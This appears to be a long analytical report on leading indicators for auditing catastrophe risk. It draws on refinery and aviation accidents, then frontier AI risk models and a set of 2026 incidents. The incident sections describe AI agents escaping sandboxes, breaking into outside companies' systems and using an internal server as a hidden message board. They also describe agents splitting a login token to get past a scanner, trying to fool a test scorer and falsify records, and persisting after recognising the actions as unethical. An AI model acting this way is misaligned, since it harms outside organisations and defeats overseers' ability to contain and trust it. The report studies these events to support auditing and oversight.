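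Comparing sources that different people control also helps. Military helicopters made nearly 11,000 flights on the routes near Reagan airport in 13 months, yet the Army had no near-miss reports from the area, and pilots in the brigade concerned had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the collision. The absence of reports from so many flights suggests that people were not reporting problems. An air traffic safety specialist, who would speak to investigators only after she had retired, described mandatory reports that nobody filed and harassment for objecting to unsafe practices. Her account suggests that fear can suppress reports even when no bonus is involved.

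Two sources are not independent if they both miss the same cases. An auditor could have counted the instructions to climb or descend using data from the airliners' recorders or from receivers on the ground, but neither source could contain an instruction that the system had withheld. The auditor should therefore ask under what conditions each source records nothing.

For each threshold, an auditor can ask who set it, on what evidence, and how often past results would have crossed it. A limit can be too loose, as at Davis-Besse, where the leak rate more than doubled but stayed far below the official maximum. A limit based on a site's own past can also fail, because any danger already present counts as normal. Flight tracks near Reagan airport showed helicopters and airplanes passing within 500 feet of each other an average of 5.6 times a month. At that rate, an alarm set at 12 a month would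 go off by chance about once in seven years and otherwise stay silent while the close encounters continued. A site needs one limit for sudden changes and another for the level of danger it is willing to accept.

Each limit also needs an action that managers have agreed on in advance, with a named person responsible and a deadline. "Review the situation" is too vague, since the FAA reviewed 874 reports and the collision still happened. A better rule would have been to close that section of Route 4 whenever airplanes were using the runway, until someone had shown that the two could operate together safely. The FAA removed the section from its charts about six weeks after the collision. The auditor can look up the last few times an indicator crossed its limit and check what people did.

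### Are indicators either ignored or corrupted?

One objection is that this leaves no good option. BP did not reward anyone for reducing releases at Texas City, and the count rose by half without much response. If BP had rewarded reductions, the count might have become as doubtful as the injury rate. The agreed actions just described make the reporting problem worse, because a manager who faces a shutdown at the tenth leak has a reason not to report it.

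Despite this dilemma, people sometimes act on a measure without being rewarded for it, as long as the information reaches someone who can use it. The NTSB found that helicopter operators around Reagan airport mostly didn't know when they had triggered a collision warning in an airliner. One operator changed its procedures after learning that it had been involved, apparently without being paid to do so.

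A company also doesn't have to base consequences on the score. Hopkins advises managers to first find out why a site did badly on an activity measure, since the staff may lack the resources to do the work, and punishing them would encourage them to fake it. A company can reward managers for how they respond to a bad result and penalise false records, so that managers fare better if they report ten leaks than if they conceal any. This still requires someone to check the records often enough to make concealment risky.

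If a company does tie pay to an indicator, it should choose failures that are hard to reinterpret and that the manager can influence. A personnel manager has little control over gas leaks but can make sure that safety-critical jobs are filled. Hopkins describes a chief executive who set such goals for each senior manager without quantifying them, then judged performance on a four-point scale. This gives managers less to manipulate, but it relies on the chief executive's judgement and would be harder for an auditor to verify.

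These measures do less to stop people from shifting effort away from work that no indicator tracks. The auditor can use part of each visit to inspect randomly chosen barriers that have no indicator, without announcing which ones in advance. If these are in much worse condition than the barriers that managers report on, the site's indicators describe only the monitored part of the plant.

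## Which measurements could track catastrophe risk at frontier AI developers?

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available. An audit of one would cover roughly three kinds of disaster. Someone could use a model to make a biological or chemical weapon that kills many people, or to carry out an enormous cyberattack. People could also lose control of an AI system that acts on its own. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same grouping as common.

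The worst of these outcomes have no past cases to count. A July 2026 study listed in *Threat Modeling*, a collection from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, considers a catastrophic cyberattack on the American power grid. Such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, making it some 10,000 times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack so far.

Auditors therefore need leading indicators here too. A refinery processes much the same materials every year, so if its barriers are as good as last year's, its risk is probably similar. At an AI developer, however, the hazard itself grows with each model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the hacking exercises in a test called Cybench in May 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% the following year. By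 mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and written working attacks on them without human guidance.

A safeguard that stops the same share of attackers as last year may now leave much more risk, because those who get through have a better tool. So an auditor needs to measure both the hazard and the barriers often. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would happen about once for every three major releases.

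### Pairing a capability with a safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, proposes a way to connect the two measurements. It starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set this level, as in aviation, where the FAA allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

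The developer then translates the tolerance into pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, such as a score on a dangerous-capability test. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable target for how well a safeguard must work. When the KRI passes a threshold, the KCI must reach a stated level, and if it can't, the developer must pause development until it can. Any two of the three quantities (the tolerance, the capability threshold and the required strength of the safeguard) determine the third.

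In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench must protect it to "security level 3" to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They add that nobody can yet establish such links reliably.

Security of that kind protects a model from thieves, but not from misuse by criminals who sign up as customers. Suppose that 200 criminal groups a year would try to use the model for an attack that causes $500 million in damage, and that the developer will tolerate a 1% chance per year that at least one succeeds because of the model. By the Poisson formula, a 1% chance corresponds to an average of about 0.01 successful attacks a year. The table shows what the safeguards would have to achieve as the model improves (every figure is invented).

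| Cybench score | Chance that a group succeeds with the model's help | Attacks a year without safeguards | Share of groups that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 20,000 | 0.01 | None |
| 60% | 1 in 500 | 0.4 | 97.5% |
| 80% | 1 in 50 | 4 | 99.75% |

The third model needs safeguards that fail a tenth as often as the second's, although its score is only a third higher. These stricter safeguards are also harder to verify. By the rule of three, testers would need about 120 failed attempts in a row to show with 95% confidence that safeguards stop 97.5% of groups, and about 1,200 to show the same for 99.75%. The testers would also have to be as skilled and patient as the criminals.

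One pair is not enough either. Suppose the second model has a 5% chance each year of being stolen and spread among all 200 groups, who can then remove its safeguards. If that happened, they would have a 33% chance of at least one successful attack, so the risk from theft alone would be about 1.6% (5% of 33%). That would exceed the developer's tolerance even if its filters stopped every customer who meant harm. Campos and colleagues therefore want separate KCIs for containment (mainly security against theft), deployment (safeguards against misuse and accidents), and what they call assurance processes, which would provide positive evidence that a model capable of causing harm will not do so. As of early 2025, nobody had shown an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models.

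### What could a developer count?

The scheme doesn't specify which measurements to use. There are four main families of candidates:

| Family | What is counted | Who holds the data | How often it occurs | Assumed link to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Harmful tasks that a model can complete | Developers and outside testers | With each major model, over many runs | People with access to the model could do the same in the real world |
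| Tests of safeguards and security | Attempts to get past filters or steal a model that succeed | Developers and the testers they admit | Filters constantly, security a few times a year | Real attackers are no better than the testers |
| Unauthorised action in test runs | Runs in which a model exceeds its instructions | Developers and outside testers | As often as testers run the model | A model that oversteps in tests will do so in use, with worse consequences |
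| Organisational measures | Overdue safety work, exceptions granted, time to detect an incident | Developers | Every month | Neglected safety work leaves barriers weaker |

Dangerous-capability tests measure the hazard, so they have no close equivalent among Hopkins's three measures for refineries. They are more like a record of how much flammable material is on the site. Some are quite realistic. In one, a model has to work through 32 steps of an attack on a simulated corporate network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats this test as the best public evidence on cyberattacks.

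Once a model solves every exercise in one of these tests, later models can't score higher, even if they are far more dangerous. Murray and colleagues looked for tests that current models had not yet mastered and that people could score objectively. They examined more than 20 and kept two: Cybench, with 40 exercises, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither measures how well a model can deceive people, although many cyberattacks begin with a deceptive email.

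A threshold on such a test also needs a justification. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) recommends a "safety score" of 0.6 on Cybench as the threshold for concern, with cybersecurity experts making the final judgement. This threshold is specific, but it is based on how existing models performed, not on an estimate of the damage a model with that score could do.

Tests of safeguards correspond to Hopkins's test-failure measure. Their results depend on whether they count requests or people. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) mentions Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of requests related to bioweapons. If refusals were independent, someone who tried 50 different requests would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company might close the account after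 the tenth request. But an auditor should still ask how many determined people get an answer, because the share of requests refused doesn't measure that.

Campos and colleagues also suggest counting how many conversations a month involve a jailbreak, a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards. This is a failure-in-use measure, which Hopkins would rank higher. But as with near-miss reports, the developer can count only the jailbreaks it notices, so a better detector would raise the count even if the danger stayed the same.

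Results for safeguards also go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of governance as the slowest to lose their value and audits of models and their filters as the fastest, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks. A refinery's relief valve also deteriorates, but not because people are searching for new ways to defeat it.

### When a model exceeds its instructions

Testers can observe unauthorised action by giving a model a task with clear limits and recording whether it stays within them. Suppose they ask two models to break into a single company's network in a simulation. The newer model also completes an unrequested attack on a supplier in 15 of 50 runs, and the older model does so in 3 of 50 (invented figures).

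This event is common enough to give the meaningful rate that Hopkins looks for. A gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such comparisons. Refinery operators could not learn this much about accident precursors in a few days.

The difference is harder to interpret, because a model completes an unrequested attack only if it attempts one and has the skill to finish it. If both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs but the older one usually failed, the newer model would be more capable but no more inclined to overstep. It would still be more dangerous, but the remedy would be different, because better training in following instructions addresses the attempts, while tighter access to networks limits the damage. Testers should therefore report attempts and completed attacks separately.

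The assumed path to loss of control also has more steps than the path from a kick to a blowout. A model that attacks the wrong target in a simulation would still have to do so in the real world, get past the developer's monitoring and resist attempts to stop it. The rate is a reasonable indicator for the start of that path, but an auditor would need other measurements for the rest, such as how often monitors notice a model exceeding its instructions.

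### Measuring the organisation

Organisational measures are the closest to those used at refineries. An auditor could ask what share of agreed safety fixes are overdue, as Texas City's process-safety group did, or how often managers waived a safety rule to let a release go ahead. She could also ask how long staff take to detect an incident.

A developer can close fixes on time by making them trivial. The number of exceptions is ambiguous in the same way as the number of near misses, because a developer that records ten may be more careless than one that records two, or just more honest. To tell which, the auditor could sample releases, check whether each one met the rules that applied to it, and see whether the exceptions she finds are in the log.

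Detection time seems the most promising of the three, because a developer can measure it with unannounced drills, as BP and Transocean did with kicks. A trusted team could copy a harmless file that resembles a model, or run an AI agent that tries to reach a forbidden server, and time how long the security staff take to notice. If they notice 18 of 20 drills within an hour, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate is about 70% to 97%. Twenty drills a year are practical, and would be enough to reveal a serious weakness, though not to confirm that detection is excellent.

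Gomez and colleagues point out that audits of this kind test whether controls work in the live system, including whether the logs record what matters. These audits also require less specialised knowledge of AI than audits of the models, since ordinary security auditors already have most of the skills. Outsiders can rerun a capability test on a model that is for sale, but they can rarely collect the information for these audits themselves. For example, only the developer knows how many of its safety fixes are overdue.

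### How do risk models turn scores into probabilities?

The example of the 200 criminal groups used invented chances of success at each Cybench score. Using the scheme in practice requires estimating those chances. SaferAI has tried to do this for cyberattacks, using a six-step method described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

Murray and colleagues built models of nine types of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each calculates

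expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They broke the chance of success into the steps an attacker must complete, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. They estimated every factor assuming attackers get no real help from AI, and a cybersecurity specialist reviewed each model. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve exercises up to a given difficulty.

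The researchers could not answer that last question with data, so they relied on experts. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached agreed to take part. The nine worked on one type of attack, ransomware against small companies, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability, then discuss them with the others and revise them. Because this took so long, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts for all nine types of attack. A computer then drew thousands of values from the estimates to produce a range for the total damage.

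In seven of the nine models, the expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and the disagreements in the results support that advice.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts expected total ransomware damage to increase by more than ten times as much as the simulated experts did. Such gaps are likely when estimates are multiplied together. If one expert puts each of ten factors 30% higher than a colleague does, her total will be almost 14 times as high.

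A stranger result is that AI appeared to reduce the damage from espionage and from ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts did argue that current AI tools could get in a skilled attacker's way. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts gave ranges that were too narrow, which can lower an average on its own. For quantities, the method takes the average to be

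average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose that without AI a successful attack most likely costs $1 million, but could cost from $0.5 million to $20 million. The average is about $4.1 million. A simulated expert might then estimate that AI raises the most likely cost to $1.2 million, with a range of $0.8 million to $2 million. The average falls to about $1.3 million, even though the expert thinks a typical attack has become worse. This is a serious fault in a model of catastrophes, because the top of the range matters most.

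### Is it better to ask about the total?

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's plainer account of the method, doubted that multiplying many narrow estimates is better than describing the AI model to experts and asking how much damage it would do. More profitable attacks would attract many more criminals, and companies that lost too much money would improve their defences. Experts can allow for both effects when they estimate the total damage, but a risk model that treats its factors as independent leaves them out.

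SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and that older research on eliciting estimates favours such questions. An explicit model also shows which factor people disagree about. The commenter answered that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree with the model itself, so the apparent consensus hides the uncertainty. SaferAI conceded that its models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static, and it hopes to use both approaches and compare them.

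Comparing an expert's estimate of the total with the model's would be more useful to an auditor than either estimate alone. She can check whether a factor in the model has changed, for example by looking at how many attackers now use AI, whereas she can't check an expert's opinion of the total. If the two totals differ by a factor of ten, she also knows not to rely on a threshold that assumes either one.

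Expected yearly damage adds up every kind of loss, and ordinary crime makes up most of it. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that developers' safety frameworks mostly consider single large attacks, whereas cybercrime causes harm through many small ones. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide. An AI model that made cybercrime 10% worse would add $50 billion to expected yearly damage, while a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack on the power grid (an invented figure) would add only $10 billion. A developer that tracked the total could therefore miss a growing risk of catastrophe, just as BP's injury rate mostly reflected accidents unrelated to explosions.

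One way around this is to model a particular disaster. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers programs that spread from computer to computer and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. It identifies the main obstacle for attackers as developing an "elite exploit", which takes over widely used software remotely without anyone having to click on anything. When experts and forecasters assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop one, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion in damage during 2026 roughly tripled.

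The survey was a small pilot, and its participants disagreed about which safeguards would help most. But the study gives developers a more specific KRI than a general hacking score. They can test whether their model helps moderately skilled people create such an exploit.

### The missing half of the models

These models mostly estimate the hazard and cover the barriers much less. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed the safeguards or because they are using a model that anyone can download and modify. This assumption is sensible for estimating the danger without safeguards, but it can't show how strong the safeguards need to be.

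Anterola and colleagues account for the barriers by multiplying the expected harm by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for access limited to approved customers, and can be higher than 1 for a model that anyone can download. The researchers chose these values themselves as illustrations and say that the evidence for them is the weakest in their risk model. A developer could replace them with its own test results if it had measured how many determined attackers its safeguards stop.

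Outside cybersecurity, the scheme is further from practical use. Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biological weapons and concluded that there was too little evidence to set a numerical threshold. SaferAI says it is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control. For AI that automates AI research, which could make several dangers worse at once, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the usual pace of AI progress and treating a clear break from it as the warning, instead of estimating harm. This indicator requires no assumptions about how a disaster would happen, but the more capable models may already exist by the time the break is clear.

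### How measurable are developers' own thresholds?

By late 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks describing how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

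All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition, and wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause in development. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI and took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, so a low score partly means that a company has not adopted SaferAI's approach. They also assessed the companies' written commitments rather than their practices. A developer with a vague document might have strict internal limits, but an outside auditor could not hold it to them.

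The wording of the thresholds supports the criticism. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks as "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold applies when a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Because Google DeepMind's threshold is based on harm and OpenAI's on what the model can do, the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic said in an earlier version of its policy that its cyber threshold was not yet clear, and it dropped the category in February 2026, although it still tests for these capabilities.

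OpenAI's version is easier to audit because testers can at least try to automate an attack on a defended network. But two auditors could disagree about what counts as reasonably well defended. To settle this in advance, the developer would have to specify the network, the number of attempts and the success rate that would meet the threshold.

More recent evidence suggests only modest progress. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold. This weakens or removes the planned response when a safeguard falls short.

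Developers are not entirely to blame for the lack of numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a field without stable scientific consensus, and a precise threshold based on a poor risk model could be worse than a vague one that prompts careful thought. But developers accept some level of risk when they release a model, even if they haven't written that level down.

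An auditor can make that level explicit by working backwards. She enters the AI model's capability score and the tested strength of its safeguards into the best available risk model and calculates the risk tolerance they imply. In the example with 200 criminal groups, if the AI model scores 60% and tests show that its safeguards stop 90% of the groups, the implied risk is about 4% a year. She can then ask the company's directors whether they are willing to sign their names to that figure and, if they say it is wrong, which assumption they would change.

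## What do the AI security incidents of 2026 show as precursor events?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents built by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI broke into the computers of outside organisations, although nobody had told them to. An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, running programs and using websites. The nearest equivalent at a refinery is a loss of containment, because each agent acted outside the environment its developer meant to keep it in. How much an auditor can learn from these break-ins depends on whether a catastrophe could start the same way.

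### What did the agents reach?

Anthropic's cases came from tests in which its Claude models had to break into a made-up company's network and find a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the test environment connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the made-up one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used. A research model broke into a third company's application.

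Google's Gemini did something similar in May, also in a test environment from Irregular where a made-up company happened to share its name with a real one. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that the model got into three companies' services.

In the Australian case, nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. The Australian Computer Society's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, on 18 June (19 June in Australia) and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

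The largest case began when OpenAI tested AI agents' hacking skill in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet. The agents got out, found login details that people had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July took control of parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examined the transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so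 they could fool it.

| Agents | What they reached | Limit on internet access | Did they stop themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | One company's credentials and database | Missing by mistake | No |
| Mythos 5 | 15 systems, and more of one security company's infrastructure | Missing by mistake | No |
| Anthropic's research model | One company's application | Missing by mistake | Yes, after breaking in |
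| Gemini | Three companies' services | Missing by mistake | Yes, after breaking in (Google's account) |
| OpenAI's agent at Medicare | Non-public statistics | Probably open, for research | Apparently not |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Live servers, credentials and four private code repositories | In place, but the agents broke through it | No |

Outside defences stopped some of this. The public registry that hosted Mythos 5's package removed it automatically after about an hour. The attack on Hugging Face faded before OpenAI noticed it, largely because many of the agents' runs ended and the rest had learned little about the scorer.

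### How long did detection take?

| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Public disclosure | Event to detection | Detection to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest case | April | 24 July | 30 July | 12–16 weeks | 6 days |
| Gemini | May | – | By 19 September | – | – (16–20 weeks from the event) |
| Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | Late September | 6–8 weeks | At least 6 weeks |
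| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days from the first break-in | 1 day |

After a developer finds an incident, it still has to tell the victim. Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations three days after it found the cases. OpenAI waited about four weeks after documenting the Medicare breach, then emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first. According to ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. Victims can't be relied on to notice incidents themselves, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had done so.

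Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection only because a 19 July alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems led its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials. The nine-day lag therefore depended partly on luck.

Time to detection is a promising indicator because auditors can compare it with the speed of an attack. OpenAI calculates that its agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. A developer that takes nine days to notice an attack like that would have to be about 17 times faster to interrupt it.

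There are signs that notification is getting faster. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The Medicare notification had taken 84 days. But recent incidents always appear to have short lags, because those that take longer to discover have not been found yet. If developers found half of all break-ins after two days and the other half after 60 (invented figures), then a month into a new monitoring programme, every break-in on its list would have a lag of two days, although the true average would be 31. An auditor can avoid this error by staging unannounced drills, or by waiting long enough for the slow cases to appear.

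### What earlier signs did OpenAI have?

On 8 May, an OpenAI agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. Within a week, other agents were leaving each other notes on that server. By 26 May, agents had used it to get online, and around then an internal team saw some of this.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the server as a message board, but advised against stopping the test as unnecessary. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the server, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Staff took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet.

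OpenAI had also seen this behaviour outside its hacking tests. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, explains why the company had paused internal use of a model built to work for long periods. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's chat system, but it followed the general instructions for the task instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published the results on a public website. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so it split the token in two to get it past the scanner.

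OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews a model's whole sequence of actions, and restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. On the day OpenAI published that report, its security staff were linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Both accounts can be true, because the first covered internal use of one model and the attack came from tests run without the usual safeguards. But an auditor who saw only the first account would have been badly misled about the company.

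Nancy Leveson's advice to monitor the assumptions behind a design fits this case well. The sandbox depended on agents being unable to communicate or get online. Both assumptions had failed by the end of May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the message board's importance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That is slightly too harsh about July, when staff did act. Their mistake was to treat the problem as a set of holes to close. The agents looked for another hole when one was closed, so a repair was much weaker evidence of safety than shutting a leaking valve would have been at a refinery.

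We should allow for hindsight here, since we don't know how many similar alerts led to nothing serious. Hindsight is less of a concern than it was for the leak at Davis-Besse, because an agent with administrator-level control of an internal server is alarming whatever happens next.

### Why doesn't a list of incidents give a rate?

By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. That number depends partly on how thoroughly OpenAI searched, so, like a count of near misses, it can rise without any increase in danger. The company was spending over $500,000 a day to search its records with AI models, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025.

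Disclosure dates are also misleading. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google was by then one of the few developers without a disclosed lapse. Charting the incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden outbreak starting in July, although they began in April at the latest, and an earlier search might have found older ones.

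Calculating an incident rate requires knowing how many runs could have produced an incident. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found unauthorised access in six, or about 1 in 23,500. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. That is 8% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%.

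In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and contained the incident within about an hour.

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, although one of Anthropic's models accounted for most of AISI's cases. AISI included attempts, most of which failed, whereas Anthropic counted only successful access to real systems. AISI had also deliberately connected every run to the internet.

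The 8% also averages over models with very different rates. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. If AISI had run each model equally often and these rates had held, the overall rate would have been 3.4%.

The interval is also too narrow, because it assumes that the runs were independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. If the 122 runs were only as informative as 40 independent ones (an invented figure), the interval would run from about 3% to 21%. The Hugging Face attack was an extreme case of dependence between agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 found the message board, but of 533 that were active on it around the time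 of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. The average risk per agent is not very informative when either no agents attack or hundreds do.

Even a precise rate from this exercise would not apply to ordinary customers, because the test conditions probably raised it. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed. But customers use these models far more than 122 times. If ordinary safeguards made such actions 100,000 times rarer, a service with ten million agent sessions a day would still have about eight of them daily (these figures are also invented).

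### Are these precursors, or faulty tests?

Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as people intend. Its models had instructions to attack and a false assurance that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Google also says Gemini was not misaligned, because it stopped once it recognised the targets were real. If these explanations are right, the remedy is to disconnect the tests properly from real systems, and we can learn little from the incidents about how people might lose control of an AI system.

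Research on minor accidents suggests judging this by whether the small event and the disaster involve the same failed barrier. For Gemini and Anthropic's research model, a network setting failed, and the models stopped themselves, though late. The other two Anthropic models are harder to excuse. Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real in its written reasoning in all four runs, but the attacks continued. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded from weak evidence that it was in a simulation.

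Anthropic points out that the newest of its three models behaved best. It adds, correctly, that three different situations are no controlled comparison.

The Hugging Face attack is a much better candidate for a precursor of losing control. The agents got past the network barrier that was in place, cooperated on a large scale, and continued even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Impossible tasks encouraged this behaviour, but people also set impossible tasks by accident in ordinary work. The Medicare breach was far smaller, but it is harder to attribute to a faulty test, because a customer might easily ask an agent to research medical spending.

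Both OpenAI and Anthropic say the safeguards on their public products would have caught these actions. An auditor could check this by replaying the recorded tasks with those safeguards switched on, as OpenAI did with some of the incidents behind its earlier pause. Its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged what they missed to be minor. But the companies' claim covers only their public products. Developers run their most capable models internally before release, often with fewer safeguards, so a real loss of control could begin in a test environment.

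None of these agents was close to causing a catastrophe. Those at Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score, and an agent would need much more than stolen credentials to resist a determined effort to shut it down. The incidents provide evidence about the early barriers to a catastrophe but very little about the later ones.

Attacks by outsiders should be counted separately. In September, Spain's data protection authority reported its first breach attributed to an AI agent. Its deputy director warns in Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026) that one notification cannot establish a statistical trend. In December, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), the AI search company Perplexity blocked an agent that was trying to obtain its cloud credentials, while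 related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies. If criminals sent these agents, the agents may have done exactly what they were told. Such cases may be precursors of catastrophic misuse, and better-behaved models would prevent them only by refusing the criminals' requests.

### What would a severity scale have to settle?

Companies already grade incidents, but by their own rules. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes how an employee followed an agent's bad advice and exposed user data to unauthorised colleagues for over two hours. Meta gave the incident the second-highest rating on its internal scale. Google decided that breaking into three outside companies did not require public disclosure, because the companies had suffered no harm.

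A common scale would need rules on at least four points:

- **The target.** A practice server, a private company and a hospital should not count equally, even if an agent gets into all three the same way.
- **The potential harm.** The scale has to say whether it grades what the agent did or what it could have done with the same access. The Medicare breach did little damage, but the agent could run commands on a government server.
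- **The barriers left.** AISI says that in several of its cases only human vigilance stood between failure and success, which is worse than a failed attempt with three technical safeguards still in place.
- **The unit.** The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident or 700, and Anthropic's four runs against one company could be one or four.

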